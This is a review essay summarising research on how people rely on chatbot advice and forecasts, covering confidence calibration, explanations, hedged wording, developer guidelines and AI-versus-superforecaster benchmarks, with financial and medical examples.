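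Chatbot advice can also make people more confident in themselves. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to plan events such as a camping trip or an office recruitment day. In one of their two studies, they randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice from a chatbot or to work without it. Receiving advice increased people's confidence in the AI and in their own planning.

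The researchers had removed an important step from each of the chatbot's plans. People who relied on the advice wrote more detailed plans, but they didn't check the advice thoroughly and missed key information. An event plan is like a forecast in that people can't tell straight away whether it is any good, but the two differ because a careful reader could have spotted the plan's missing step.

### Explanations and sources

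People defer to machines that give only a number, but chatbots nearly always give reasons as well. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such reasons in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each person saw correct and wrong answers from a fictional AI called Theta, with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources. Participants then gave their own answer and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 7.

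| Theta's reply | Agreed when it was correct | Agreed when it was wrong | Confidence when it was correct | Confidence when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% | 4.55 | 4.92 |
| With explanation | 78% | 83% | 5.26 | 5.47 |
| With sources | 73% | 68% | 5.50 | 5.43 |
| With both | 80% | 77% | 5.83 | 5.61 |

Explanations made participants more likely to agree with both correct and wrong answers. Agreement with wrong answers was high partly because the questions chosen were hard. Fewer than half of the people in a pilot had answered each one correctly, so many participants would have given the wrong answer without any help.

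Sources reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 68%, but also made people more confident. Participants who saw a wrong answer with sources rated their confidence at 5.43, compared with 4.92 for those who saw the wrong answer alone. Some of this increase was justified, because the participants who saw sources were also right more often.

Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source link. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't, though people who click may be more careful in other ways. When Theta gave a correct answer without sources, adding an explanation reduced the share of participants who said they would probably ask a follow-up question from 71% to 28%.

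Contradictions helped people notice errors. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil, for example, answered "yes" but gave population figures that work out to about half. Participants agreed with 70% of the wrong answers that had these explanations and 83% of the other wrong answers. Kim and colleagues didn't plan the contradictions, so the three questions may also have differed from the other nine in other ways.

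AI explanations can do harm even when people have some training. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 medical students. Misleading AI explanations made their diagnoses less accurate, while correct ones did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation. Students who saw the misleading explanations were not reliably more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

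The increase in confidence is more likely to carry over to share forecasts than the help sources gave in catching errors. Participants caught Theta's errors because a source gave a different figure or the explanation contradicted itself. These clues are much less likely to expose a poor share forecast, so an investor who opens every link may find no reason to doubt the number and become more confident in it. Extra length alone might also raise her confidence, since Steyvers and colleagues found that longer answers made people more confident without making them more accurate.

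### Conversational style

In Liao and Sundar's *Chat but Verify*, people also found a chatbot's information more credible when it wrote in a more conversational way. The researchers told 477 people that they were helping to test an AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question and received false information in reply. One example of a false claim, given in McVerry's *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (2026), is that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

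Liao and Sundar attribute this to a change in how people see the machine. Many people assume that machines are mechanical and incapable of subjective judgment. A conversational style made participants less likely to assume this, so they trusted the assistant more. This could matter for forecasts because people may think that predicting a market or a patient's recovery takes intuition as well as calculation, and a chatbot that talks like an experienced adviser could seem capable of both.

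The experiment also tested ways of prompting people to check the chatbot's replies. Some participants saw a small warning icon, some could click a button to check the information, some had to click it before going on, and some had none of these. The icon alone did not reduce trust. Only people who clicked the button became more sceptical, and nearly half of those who had the choice clicked it. The button showed whether evidence supported the reply, so it would help less with a forecast.

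Liao and Sundar measured how credible people found the information, but did not ask them to act on it or estimate how likely an outcome was. A friendlier chatbot may well make people more confident in a forecast, but this experiment doesn't show by how much.

### When the AI disagrees

AI advice can also make people less confident. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld with 440 people. After a short conversation, each participant gave another player some money, predicted how much the other player had given in return and rated their confidence. They then saw an estimate that supposedly came from AI and made a final prediction. The researchers always set the estimate above or below the participant's first prediction.

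Participants became less confident after seeing the estimate, especially those who rejected it. A person could therefore keep her prediction, giving the advice a weight of 0, and still be influenced by it. Some people also judged well when to follow the advice. Among those whose confidence matched their accuracy, 48% of the less confident moved towards the estimate, compared with 14% of the more confident. The experiment had no group without advice, so part of the fall in confidence may have come from thinking about the question a second time.

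This seems to conflict with the film experiments, in which wrong answers from AI more than doubled people's confidence. The order of events may explain the difference. Soleimanof and Neufeld's participants had already committed to a number, so the estimate challenged it. Marcoccia and colleagues' participants could consult the AI before answering, and many probably had no answer yet for it to contradict. Agreement can instead raise confidence, as in the simulated drone missions, where people became surer even when a robot agreed with them at random.

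An investor's confidence may therefore depend on whether she forms a view first and whether the chatbot challenges it. If she asks for a forecast before making her own, she has nothing to compare it with. If she says that she expects the share to rise, the chatbot may only give her reasons that support her view. Colleagues are more likely to disagree with her, which could be why the executives who discussed Nvidia with their peers became less likely to forecast its price to the cent.

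## What deployed chatbots say and how people use their forecasts

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers chose or shaped the adviser's answers, but ordinary users get whatever a commercial chatbot produces. Whether users defer to a chatbot too much depends partly on how confident it sounds and how accurate it is. Researchers have measured both, but they know much less about how people use the answers.

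### How sure the answers sound

Language models rarely express confidence or doubt unless someone asks them to. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave 284 exam questions to nine GPT, Llama and Claude models in 2023. With an ordinary prompt, only about 5% of answers contained phrases such as "I'm certain" or "I'm not sure". When the prompts encouraged such phrases, the models used more confident ones than hesitant ones. Answers with confident phrases were right more often, but still only 53% of the time, compared with 32% for answers with hesitant phrases and 25% for random guessing.

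GPT-4o, a newer model, did better. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) tested it on about 7,500 exam questions in each of five languages, prompting it to express its confidence. Across languages, 15% of its confident answers were wrong. In English, 89% of its confident answers were right, compared with 81% of all its answers. Two smaller Llama models were wrong in 39% and 49% of their confident answers, and how confident they sounded had almost no connection with their accuracy.

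Rathi and colleagues also recruited 45 bilingual people for each of three languages besides English. Participants saw hard geography questions and only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's". They then chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer.

| Language | GPT-4o's confident answers that were wrong | Confident openings that people relied on |
|---|---|---|
| English | 11% | 66% |
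| French | 16% | 55% |
| German | 15% | 62% |
| Japanese | 15% | 79% |

GPT-4o matched each language's norms for expressing confidence, hedging in 59% of its Japanese answers and sounding confident in 80% of its Mandarin answers. Japanese speakers still relied on replies in Japanese more than on replies in English, even when the replies were hesitant. Hedges are so common in Japanese that they may signal little doubt.

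Rathi and colleagues multiply the two columns to estimate the risk that someone will rely on a confident wrong answer, which comes to 7% in English and 12% in Japanese. These figures are projections, because the two columns come from different sets of questions. They also don't show that people relied too much on the answers. Someone who doesn't know the capital of Kiribati can reasonably accept an answer that is right 89% of the time, unless looking it up is easy.

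Plain wording may matter most, since models usually answer without any sign of confidence or doubt. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people relied on plain statements such as "The answer is..." nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on confident ones. A typical share forecast, such as "The price will probably reach $112", can therefore persuade people without expressing strong confidence.

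These results come from exam questions and from models that developers have since replaced. Current models have more knowledge, so fewer of their confident answers to such questions will be wrong. But no amount of knowledge will let a model predict correctly 89% of the time whether a share will rise next month. If a chatbot's knowledge improves and its tone stays the same, it will become better calibrated on exam questions but remain overconfident about share prices.

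When researchers ask chatbots for numbers, the overconfidence is measurable but milder. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o ten years of past monthly returns for each of 500 randomly chosen cases and asked for a range that would contain the next month's return 80% of the time. The ranges contained 69% of the actual returns. A range from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the past returns would have contained 78%, so the model did worse than a simple summary of the same data. Its forecasts averaged 2.0%, while the actual returns averaged 1.1%. For a $100 share, that means forecasting about $102 instead of $101, a much smaller error than a confident prediction of $112 would usually be.

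### Why training rewards a definite answer

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess because tests reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 55% chance of being right therefore earns 0.55 points on average, and even a guess with a 1% chance scores better on average than declining to answer. Developers who train and select models to do well on such tests will tend to get models that guess.

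Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses three, so a guess with a 55% chance of being right scores an average of 0.55 − 3 × 0.45 = −0.80 points. A model would then score best by answering only when it is at least 75% likely to be right.

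A chatbot can answer a forecasting question with a probability instead of a guess or a refusal. If a share has a 55% chance of rising, the best answer under the Brier score is "55%". But if developers give a point only for predicting the right direction, adding that the chance is barely better than even doesn't raise the model's score.

Human preferences also push chatbots toward sounding confident. Developers train chatbots partly by asking people which of two answers they prefer and rewarding the model for producing the preferred kind. Zhou and colleagues found that this stage of training contributed substantially to the models' confident style, and that the people comparing answers were biased against ones that expressed uncertainty. The students who preferred an overconfident financial adviser could have chosen a different one, but the same preference can shape a chatbot before anyone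 uses it.

Models also have trouble recognising when a question has no answer. *AbstentionBench* (2025), by Kirichenko and colleagues, tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including some with unknown answers, false premises or missing information. Larger models were little better at declining to answer. Models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning were worse at it, by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. A carefully written instruction helped but didn't fix the problem. The test covers 2025 models and is stricter than a forecasting question, which can be answered with a probability. Still, the results suggest that training a model to find answers can weaken its ability to recognise when there is none.

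### What developers ask of their models

Developers' written rules set a higher standard. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI told them to communicate uncertainty whenever it would or should affect what the user does. It also ranked possible replies from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

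That ranking suits a question about geography better than one about next month's share price. Nobody can know in advance whether a confident share forecast will be right, and if the chance of a rise is 55%, a confident prediction of a rise falls in the best category more often than in the worst. The general instruction is more useful here, since an investor who learns that the chance is only 55% may well buy fewer shares.

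In a constitution published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its Claude models to be calibrated and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than they have. This standard applies to forecasts because it doesn't depend on how the event turns out.

Neither document shows how a chatbot behaves when someone asks about money. University of Georgia's *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* describes research in which different chatbots gave different recommendations. When asked about an investment, Google's Gemini recommended a financial professional instead of giving an amount. An investor's chance of getting a definite number may therefore depend on which chatbot she uses.

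### How accurate AI forecasts have become

People should defer more to AI forecasts now than they should have in 2023, because the forecasts are much better. The usual human standard is "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with them on questions about events that haven't happened yet. Some questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Software generates the others from databases of share prices, economic statistics and similar series.

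Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that a preview version of Grok 4.20 had a Brier score of 0.102 (lower is better) on forecasts made in October 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a year earlier, had scored 0.117. The superforecasters were then 0.017 ahead of the leading models. By July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported no statistically significant difference between the superforecasters and several AI systems. The best of these systems, from the company Cassi AI, searched for recent information and then combined several models' forecasts.

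The leaderboard gives a "Brier Index", on which 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess, according to Epoch AI. That month the superforecasters scored 69.3 and the fourth-ranked entry scored 67.7, according to *AI reaches human superforecaster range* by Lightning Rod, which made the entry. These correspond to Brier scores of roughly 0.09 and 0.10.

The human baseline in this comparison is not very reliable. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, mostly alone, and rarely updated them, although they normally discuss and revise their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but the Forecasting Research Institute also acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable with time.

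On questions from prediction markets, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) reported a Brier score of about 0.039 for superforecasters in the spring, compared with 0.059 for the best AI. By August the superforecasters' score was about 0.060, according to *The copier line*, an analysis of the leaderboard. Their forecasts hadn't changed, so the difference must have come from how ForecastBench counts questions and adjusts for their difficulty. The change in their score was as large as the spring gap between them and the best AI. Their score is also based on only 57 resolved market questions.

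Metaculus avoids the problem of an old baseline by having ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI "bots" answer the same new questions. To calculate the head-to-head score for a yes-or-no question, it divides the probability the bots gave to what happened by the probability the professionals gave, then multiplies the natural logarithm of that ratio by 100. The scores below come from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The last column converts each average score into the typical ratio between the two probabilities.

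| Tournament | Bots' average score | Bots' probability for the actual outcome, compared with the professionals' |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower |

In the spring of 2025, when the professionals gave a 60% chance to something that then happened, the bots would typically have given it about 49%. By the summer of 2026 the two teams were practically equal, although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems also did well in an open competition, the Metaculus Cup, where they held five of the top ten places in August, though de Neufville works with a company that makes one of those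 systems.

In the summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the team of ten. Asking several chatbots about a share price is therefore no substitute for asking a good one.

A good tournament bot also differs from the chatbot most people use. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the bots that Metaculus itself ran in the spring. Their prompt asked for the outcome if nothing changed, one way the answer could be "no", one way it could be "yes", and then a probability. Each bot searched the news, forecast five times and combined the results. With GPT-5.1, a setting that allowed more reasoning raised the average score from 4.6 to 11.3 points against the other Metaculus bots. A user who asks a chatbot whether a share will rise gets none of this unless the chatbot does it unprompted. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimates that ordinary ChatGPT and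 Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems, which would still make them very good.

So someone with no special knowledge should usually give a lot of weight to a current AI system's probability when the question resembles those in the tournaments. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that a company will file to go public by March, and a system with a strong record estimates 8%, she isn't overweighting its forecast by adopting a number close to 8%.

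### Questions that stay hard for everyone

A forecaster can get a good average score even if some questions are unpredictable. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would get a Brier score of 0.06 on questions where the right probability was always about 94% or 6%. Careful research can make the answers to many tournament questions nearly certain. One spring question was where March 2026 would rank among the warmest Marches on record, and the answer depends partly on temperatures that have been rising for decades. But if a share has a 55% chance of rising, neither superforecasters nor AI systems can expect a Brier score better than 0.2475.

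Even a crude base rate can improve forecasts. In the spring tournament, 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved "no". Someone who knew only this and answered 33% every time would have scored 0.221, which is better than the 0.25 for answering 50%. A forecaster's skill is the improvement over a baseline like this, and there is little room for improvement on questions about market prices.

In *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, Vaticinus Research (2026) tested leading models on 25 rounds of ForecastBench and found that they added almost no information to the price in a busy prediction market. Newer models added no more than older ones. Superforecasters added considerably more, but the comparison used only one round of their forecasts. Good Judgment points out that forecasts from GPT-4.5, an earlier model, correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown.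 A user who repeats the market's estimate does well, but has little reason to treat a chatbot's agreement with the market as independent confirmation.

Good Judgment also describes a test in which the *Financial Times* compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on US interest-rate decisions. The AI matched the market. Before the September 2025 decision, the superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while the market gave it a little over 90%. The cut happened, so the superforecasters scored better, but only by about 0.006 if the market's figure was 92%. If there had been no cut, they would have received the worst possible score. One success can't justify such certainty. A record over many decisions could, and Good Judgment says that its forecasters have consistently beaten the market on them.

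Share prices are still partly predictable. Chen and colleagues cite several studies in which GPT models forecast daily share returns from news headlines with some success. Such a small advantage can be valuable to a fund that spreads its money across hundreds of shares, but the return for an investor who buys one share on a chatbot's recommendation still depends almost entirely on chance.

AI forecasts also deserve caution on conditional questions, such as how a patient will fare if she has an operation, and on questions about the pace of AI progress. Alexander reports that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and that experts still consider them weaker than the best people. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year,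 and it did. That miss alone could be chance, but Alexander says top forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year, which suggests a shared bias.

If a chatbot tells the investor that her $100 share will reach $112, she shouldn't accept the number just because the chatbot is good at predicting stock-market listings or temperature records. She should ask for a probability or a range, and be suspicious if the answer is far from the base rate and the chatbot has no information that the market lacks.

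### What surveys say about use

In a survey of 4,000 Americans by the data company JD Power, 40% said they had used AI to help manage their finances in the previous three months, according to Michigan Public's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* (2026). More than a third of those users said AI had helped them make smarter financial decisions, about the same proportion as among people who had received advice from their bank.

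That survey covers everything from budgeting to investing, so it doesn't show how many people asked for a forecast. A 2024 survey by the investment publisher Motley Fool, which Chen and colleagues cite, came closer to measuring this. Two thirds of respondents had used ChatGPT to help make investment decisions, and 35% used a language model to make the final decision on whether to buy or sell a share. But all respondents already used generative AI, and Motley Fool sells advice to investors, so the figures are weak evidence about the general public.

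Healthwell's *Can AI help with money decisions?*, a consumer guide, mentions another survey in which many younger users felt more confident after getting financial advice from AI. More than half said the advice had led them to make at least one poor decision. These answers suggest excess confidence but don't establish it, because a decision that someone regrets may have been a sensible one that turned out badly, and people are likely to remember advice that lost them money. Feeling more confident about one's finances is also different from being too sure that a particular share will rise.

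Surveys such as these measure how often people consult chatbots. That doesn't show what people would have predicted without the chatbot or how sure they became after using it, so the surveys can't establish whether people overweight its advice or become overconfident.

Chat logs are more detailed, but they usually don't show how a forecast affected what someone did either. An investor might ask about a share, receive a prediction of $112 and write that she will buy. But she may have decided to buy before she asked, or she may change her mind after closing the chat. Matching logs to brokerage accounts would show what she bought, but not what she would have bought if the chatbot had declined to forecast. Researchers can estimate that by recording people's views before the advice or by randomly varying the advice they receive.

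### A field experiment with bank customers

Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, did both with customers of a large German savings bank. In late 2021 they recruited 137 visitors to two branches and analysed the decisions of 130. Each customer saw details of ten real personal loans, such as the amount, the interest rate and the borrower's income, and received €100 per loan to invest or keep. The customers made each decision before and after seeing advice. A lottery paid some of them according to one of their decisions, so they had a reason to choose well.

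The adviser was a statistical model, not a chatbot. Yang and colleagues had trained it on more than a million past loans to predict which borrowers would fail to repay, and it was right 73% of the time on loans it hadn't seen. Loan defaults are therefore easier to predict than coin tosses but harder to get right than trivia questions. A borrower's circumstances help predict default, but nobody can foresee every illness or lost job.

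One group of customers received the model's own advice. Another received advice from bankers who saw the model's risk assessment before making the final recommendation. A third received the bankers' advice without knowing that AI was involved. For four of the ten loans, the AI and the bankers gave identical advice, which allowed a direct comparison. Customers' final decisions matched the advice 68% of the time when it came from AI alone and 79% when it came from a banker working with AI.

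These percentages show how often customers' decisions matched the recommendation, not how much weight customers gave it. With only two options, a customer who tossed a coin would match it half the time, and one who had agreed with it from the start would count as following it. The gap between the groups is more informative, and it remained after Yang and colleagues accounted for customers' first decisions and for differences in the advice on the other six loans.

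The customers seem to have relied too little on the AI. Its advice and the bankers' version were each right about seven of the ten loans, but customers followed the bankers' version more and earned more as a result. Telling customers that the banker had used AI didn't detectably change how closely they followed the advice.

An online experiment by the same researchers suggests that people followed the joint advice because they felt more emotional trust in it, not because they thought it would be more accurate. In the bank, the banker's presence also mattered more for the riskier loans, where customers had less reason to feel sure of the outcome. In this case reassurance led people towards useful advice, but it would work just as well for a bad forecast. A bank could make customers more willing to follow an AI's share predictions by having an employee sign them, even if the employee could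 predict the price no better than the AI.

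## Trials of uncertainty expressed in words

Chatbots usually answer without expressing doubt, so an obvious remedy is to have them say when they are unsure. In several trials, this made people less likely to follow wrong answers, but sometimes less likely to follow right ones too. Nearly all of these trials used questions that somebody could answer, so the results apply more directly to questions about medical facts than to predictions of next month's share price.

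### "I'm not sure" and "it's not clear"

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that most people can't answer and that a quick search doesn't settle. Participants could use any source they liked. One group worked without AI. The other three saw replies from a fictional AI search engine that was right on four questions and wrong on four. Half the replies began with a hedge in two of these groups, written in the first person for one ("I'm not sure, but it seems like") and impersonally for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The third group saw no hedges. The researchers chose at random which replies to hedge, so a hedge didn't indicate whether the answer was right.

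People answered 64% of the questions correctly when the AI's replies had no hedges, 68% when the hedges were impersonal, and 73% when they were in the first person. The group without AI did best, at 74%, which is unsurprising because half the AI's answers were wrong. Only the first-person hedges improved accuracy significantly over the unhedged replies. This is weak evidence that they work better than impersonal ones, because accuracy did not differ significantly between the two hedged groups.

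The table compares hedged and unhedged replies within each of those groups.

| Group and reply | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| First-person group, no hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| First-person group, hedge | 89.2% | 48.0% |
| Impersonal group, no hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| Impersonal group, hedge | 83.1% | 52.0% |

The impersonal hedge caused a larger drop than the first-person hedge in how often people followed wrong answers, but also in how often they followed right ones. The first-person group was also warier of wrong answers that had no hedge, perhaps because repeated statements of "I'm not sure" make an AI seem less reliable in general. These estimates come from an exploratory analysis, so they are rough.

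Whether such hedges help depends on how often the AI is right. On these figures, a randomly placed first-person hedge prevents 8.4 mistakes per 100 wrong answers and causes 3.0 mistakes per 100 right answers, so it improves people's accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 74% of the time. The limit for the impersonal hedge is about 57%. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right 90% of the time, hedging its answers at random would lower their accuracy by about 2 percentage points with the first-person wording and 9 with the impersonal wording.

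The hedges had little effect on how sure people were of their own answers. On a five-point scale, average confidence was 4.26 after a first-person hedge and 4.42 without one. In the impersonal group, it was 4.18 after a hedge and 4.36 without one. People can therefore become more willing to reject an AI's answer and still feel nearly as sure of their own.

Hedging also led people to check other sources. In the first-person group, participants said they searched the internet themselves for 34% of hedged replies and 23% of unhedged ones. A search can find a medical fact, but an investor who searches for next month's share price will find only other people's forecasts, and she may choose one that sounds more confident.

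First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system. People rated their willingness at 2.91 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.25 without hedges and 3.36 with impersonal hedges. A company that wants people to keep using its chatbot therefore has a reason to avoid phrases like "I'm not sure", even if they would help users.

### Wording that follows the model's confidence

A hedge should be more useful if it appears when the model is likely to be wrong. Language models have some of the information this requires, because they assign a probability to each possible answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared this internal confidence with users' confidence in the answers. They showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all since superseded, to multiple-choice exam questions or trivia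 questions. Each participant saw 40 answers and estimated the chance that each was right.

People who read the models' ordinary explanations usually thought the answers were more accurate than they were. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. Participants' confidence was higher for the right one only about 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The models' internal confidence contained useful information about their reliability that their explanations didn't convey.

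In a second experiment, 179 people saw answers that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Each step up in wording made people significantly more confident that the answer was right. They also trusted GPT-3.5's long explanations (a median of 115 words) more than its short ones (34 words), and short ones more than replies of about nine words that gave only the opening phrase and the answer. The extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A hedge may therefore have less effect when several paragraphs about earnings and interest rates follow it.

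Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a chatbot whose wording matches its internal confidence. They kept only the responses in which a participant happened to see "not sure" when the model's confidence was low, "somewhat sure" when it was middling and "sure" when it was high. In these responses, participants' confidence was much closer to the models' accuracy, and participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

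However, participants' own answers were no more accurate than the AI's. In the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions. They could tell from the matched wording that an answer was doubtful, but they didn't know enough to find a better one.

This would still be a success on an unpredictable question. Nobody can give the investor a much better answer than a 55% chance of a rise, but she can avoid a large loss by not treating 55% as 90%. The method would work for forecasts only if the model's confidence in them were also accurate, which this experiment did not test. GPT-4o was somewhat overconfident when Chen and colleagues asked it to forecast share returns.

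Words also convey probabilities imprecisely. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. The meaning also depends on how serious the outcome is. People thought "possible" meant a higher probability when it described a risk of deafness than an equally common risk of insomnia. A patient who hears that a serious complication is "possible" may therefore overestimate the risk.

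Commercial chatbots don't reliably match their wording to their accuracy either. Ulmer and colleagues tested five and found that the relationship between confident or hesitant wording and correct answers ranged from perfect to reversed, so a user who has learned to interpret one chatbot's hedges could be misled by another's.

### A standing disclaimer

A simpler approach is to attach the same warning to every answer. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested such a warning with 400 people. Participants answered two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. After each answer, they saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again, with a bonus for accuracy. The researchers varied at random whether the advice was good or bad.

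One group saw the advice alone. Another also saw a reminder to "verify this information" because the chatbot "may not have complete information about your context". A third group saw the advice with uncertain words highlighted in red, and a fourth saw the reasoning without the final answer. The table shows how often people followed the advice when it differed from their first answer. For the jars, people counted as following the advice if they gave it a weight above 0.5.

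| Form of advice | Logic: followed good advice | Logic: followed bad advice | Jars: followed good advice | Jars: followed bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 66% | 56% | 80% | 61% |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 74% | 53% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 80% | 58% |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 37% | 45% | 45% |

On the logic questions, leaving out the answer and highlighting significantly reduced how often people followed bad advice, but people also seemed to follow good advice less. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the balance. Without it, people were about 1.2 times as likely to follow good advice as bad, and with it about 1.6 times. None of the changes significantly improved the balance in the jar task or people's final accuracy on either task.

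The disclaimer helped on the logic questions even though the same sentence appeared under good and bad advice. It may have prompted people to check the argument, which can expose a mistake in a logic question. People had less to check with the jars, and an investor has even less to check with a share forecast.

Bo and colleagues also found that, on the logic questions, people's confidence rose more after they made the wrong choice about whether to follow the advice than after they made the right one. The disclaimer helped a little. Among people who saw it, those who followed bad advice gained less confidence than those who followed good advice.

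Expressing doubt can also make an AI more persuasive. Xu, Song and Lee (2025) had 156 people play Codenames, a word-guessing game, with advice that expressed high, medium or low uncertainty. Medium uncertainty led to more trust, more satisfaction and better performance than high or low uncertainty, regardless of the AI's accuracy. Where the stakes are higher, a tone that increases trust in an inaccurate adviser could do harm. Some of Kim and colleagues' participants suspected that the AI hedged to be more persuasive, and one suggested that it did so to seem human and thoughtful.

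In a trial with 192 people and similar medical questions, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) found that shading individual words by how uncertain the model was also made people agree with the model more. This may be because readers took the unshaded words as confirmed.

### "70% sure" and "a 70% chance"

Users can't tell from "I'm not sure" why the AI is unsure. Of the 186 people who saw hedges in Kim and colleagues' trial, 102 thought the AI had been unable to answer that particular question, for example because it had found conflicting information. Only ten thought the question itself was inherently difficult. The majority's reading is sensible for a medical fact, but it would be a mistake for a share price, because the user would conclude that a better-informed adviser could answer with confidence.

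English can mark this difference, since "70% sure" suggests missing knowledge and "a 70% chance" suggests randomness. Ülkümen, Fox and Malle (2016) tested this in *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty*, using 965 statements of uncertainty from *New York Times* articles published in 2008 and 2009. Speakers used words such as "chance" and "likely" in 71% of statements about future events and 45% of statements about past events. In the rest they used "sure", "confident" or "certain".

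Listeners draw conclusions from how a speaker words uncertainty. In another study, students read pairs of statements about the same event and judged what each speaker was thinking about. In one pair, Colin is "70% sure" that he will win a poker tournament, while Shane thinks there is "a 70% chance" that he will. Students tended to think that Colin was considering his own skill and that Shane was considering the skill of all the players. The 105 students in the main analysis gave the predicted answer on an average of 7.8 out of ten items, compared with the five expected from guessing.

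The wording also affects which evidence people use. Ülkümen and colleagues asked 299 students how likely it was that a friend had worn a cap to class the day before. The students read that their impression of seeing the cap was either vague or clearer, and that the friend wore one either a few times a week or almost every day. The impression mattered more when they completed "I am __% sure", while the friend's habits mattered more when they completed "there is a __% chance". An investor who thinks in terms of chances may therefore pay more attention to how often similar shares rise and less to her impression of the company.

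A chatbot could express the same forecast either way. It could write, "I'm 55% sure the share will be higher in a month. Demand looks strong, but I haven't seen the latest sales figures." Or it could write, "There is about a 55% chance the share will be higher in a month. Similar shares rise in about 55% of months, and the result will depend mostly on news that nobody has yet."

Both replies state the same probability and would earn the same Brier score, but they suggest different next steps. After the first, the investor might look up the sales figures, ask the chatbot to think harder or pay for a better model. If the figures are good, she may feel entitled to be 80% sure, although the share price probably reflects them already. After the second, she has no missing fact to look for and is left with the decisions that excess confidence damages, which are how much to buy and whether she could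 afford a fall in the price.

People may also defer more to a speaker who says "sure". In work that Ülkümen and colleagues had not yet published, most people said they would rather submit an essay to a journal whose editor was "80% sure" of publishing it than to one whose editor saw "an 80% chance". The preference was much weaker when the speakers were mail clerks, so it seems to depend on believing that the speaker has relevant expertise. Many people think chatbots have expertise, so a chatbot that says "I'm 55% sure" might persuade them more than one that says "there's a 55% chance".

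An adviser's choice of words can also affect their reputation. In this unpublished work, people thought an executive who was "70% sure" that sales would rise was more likely to be promoted if sales rose, and more likely to lose their job if sales didn't, than one who said there was a 70% chance. If people judge chatbots the same way, a chatbot that says it is "sure" the price will rise will get too much credit in the 55 months out of 100 when it does.

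Many questions need both kinds of wording. A doctor's chatbot might answer, "I don't know whether your disease has spread, but a scan would show this. If it hasn't spread, about 80 in 100 similar patients recover." The patient then knows that the scan is worth having and that, even if it shows no spread, there is about a one-in-five chance of not recovering. "I'm fairly confident that you'll recover" leaves out both facts.

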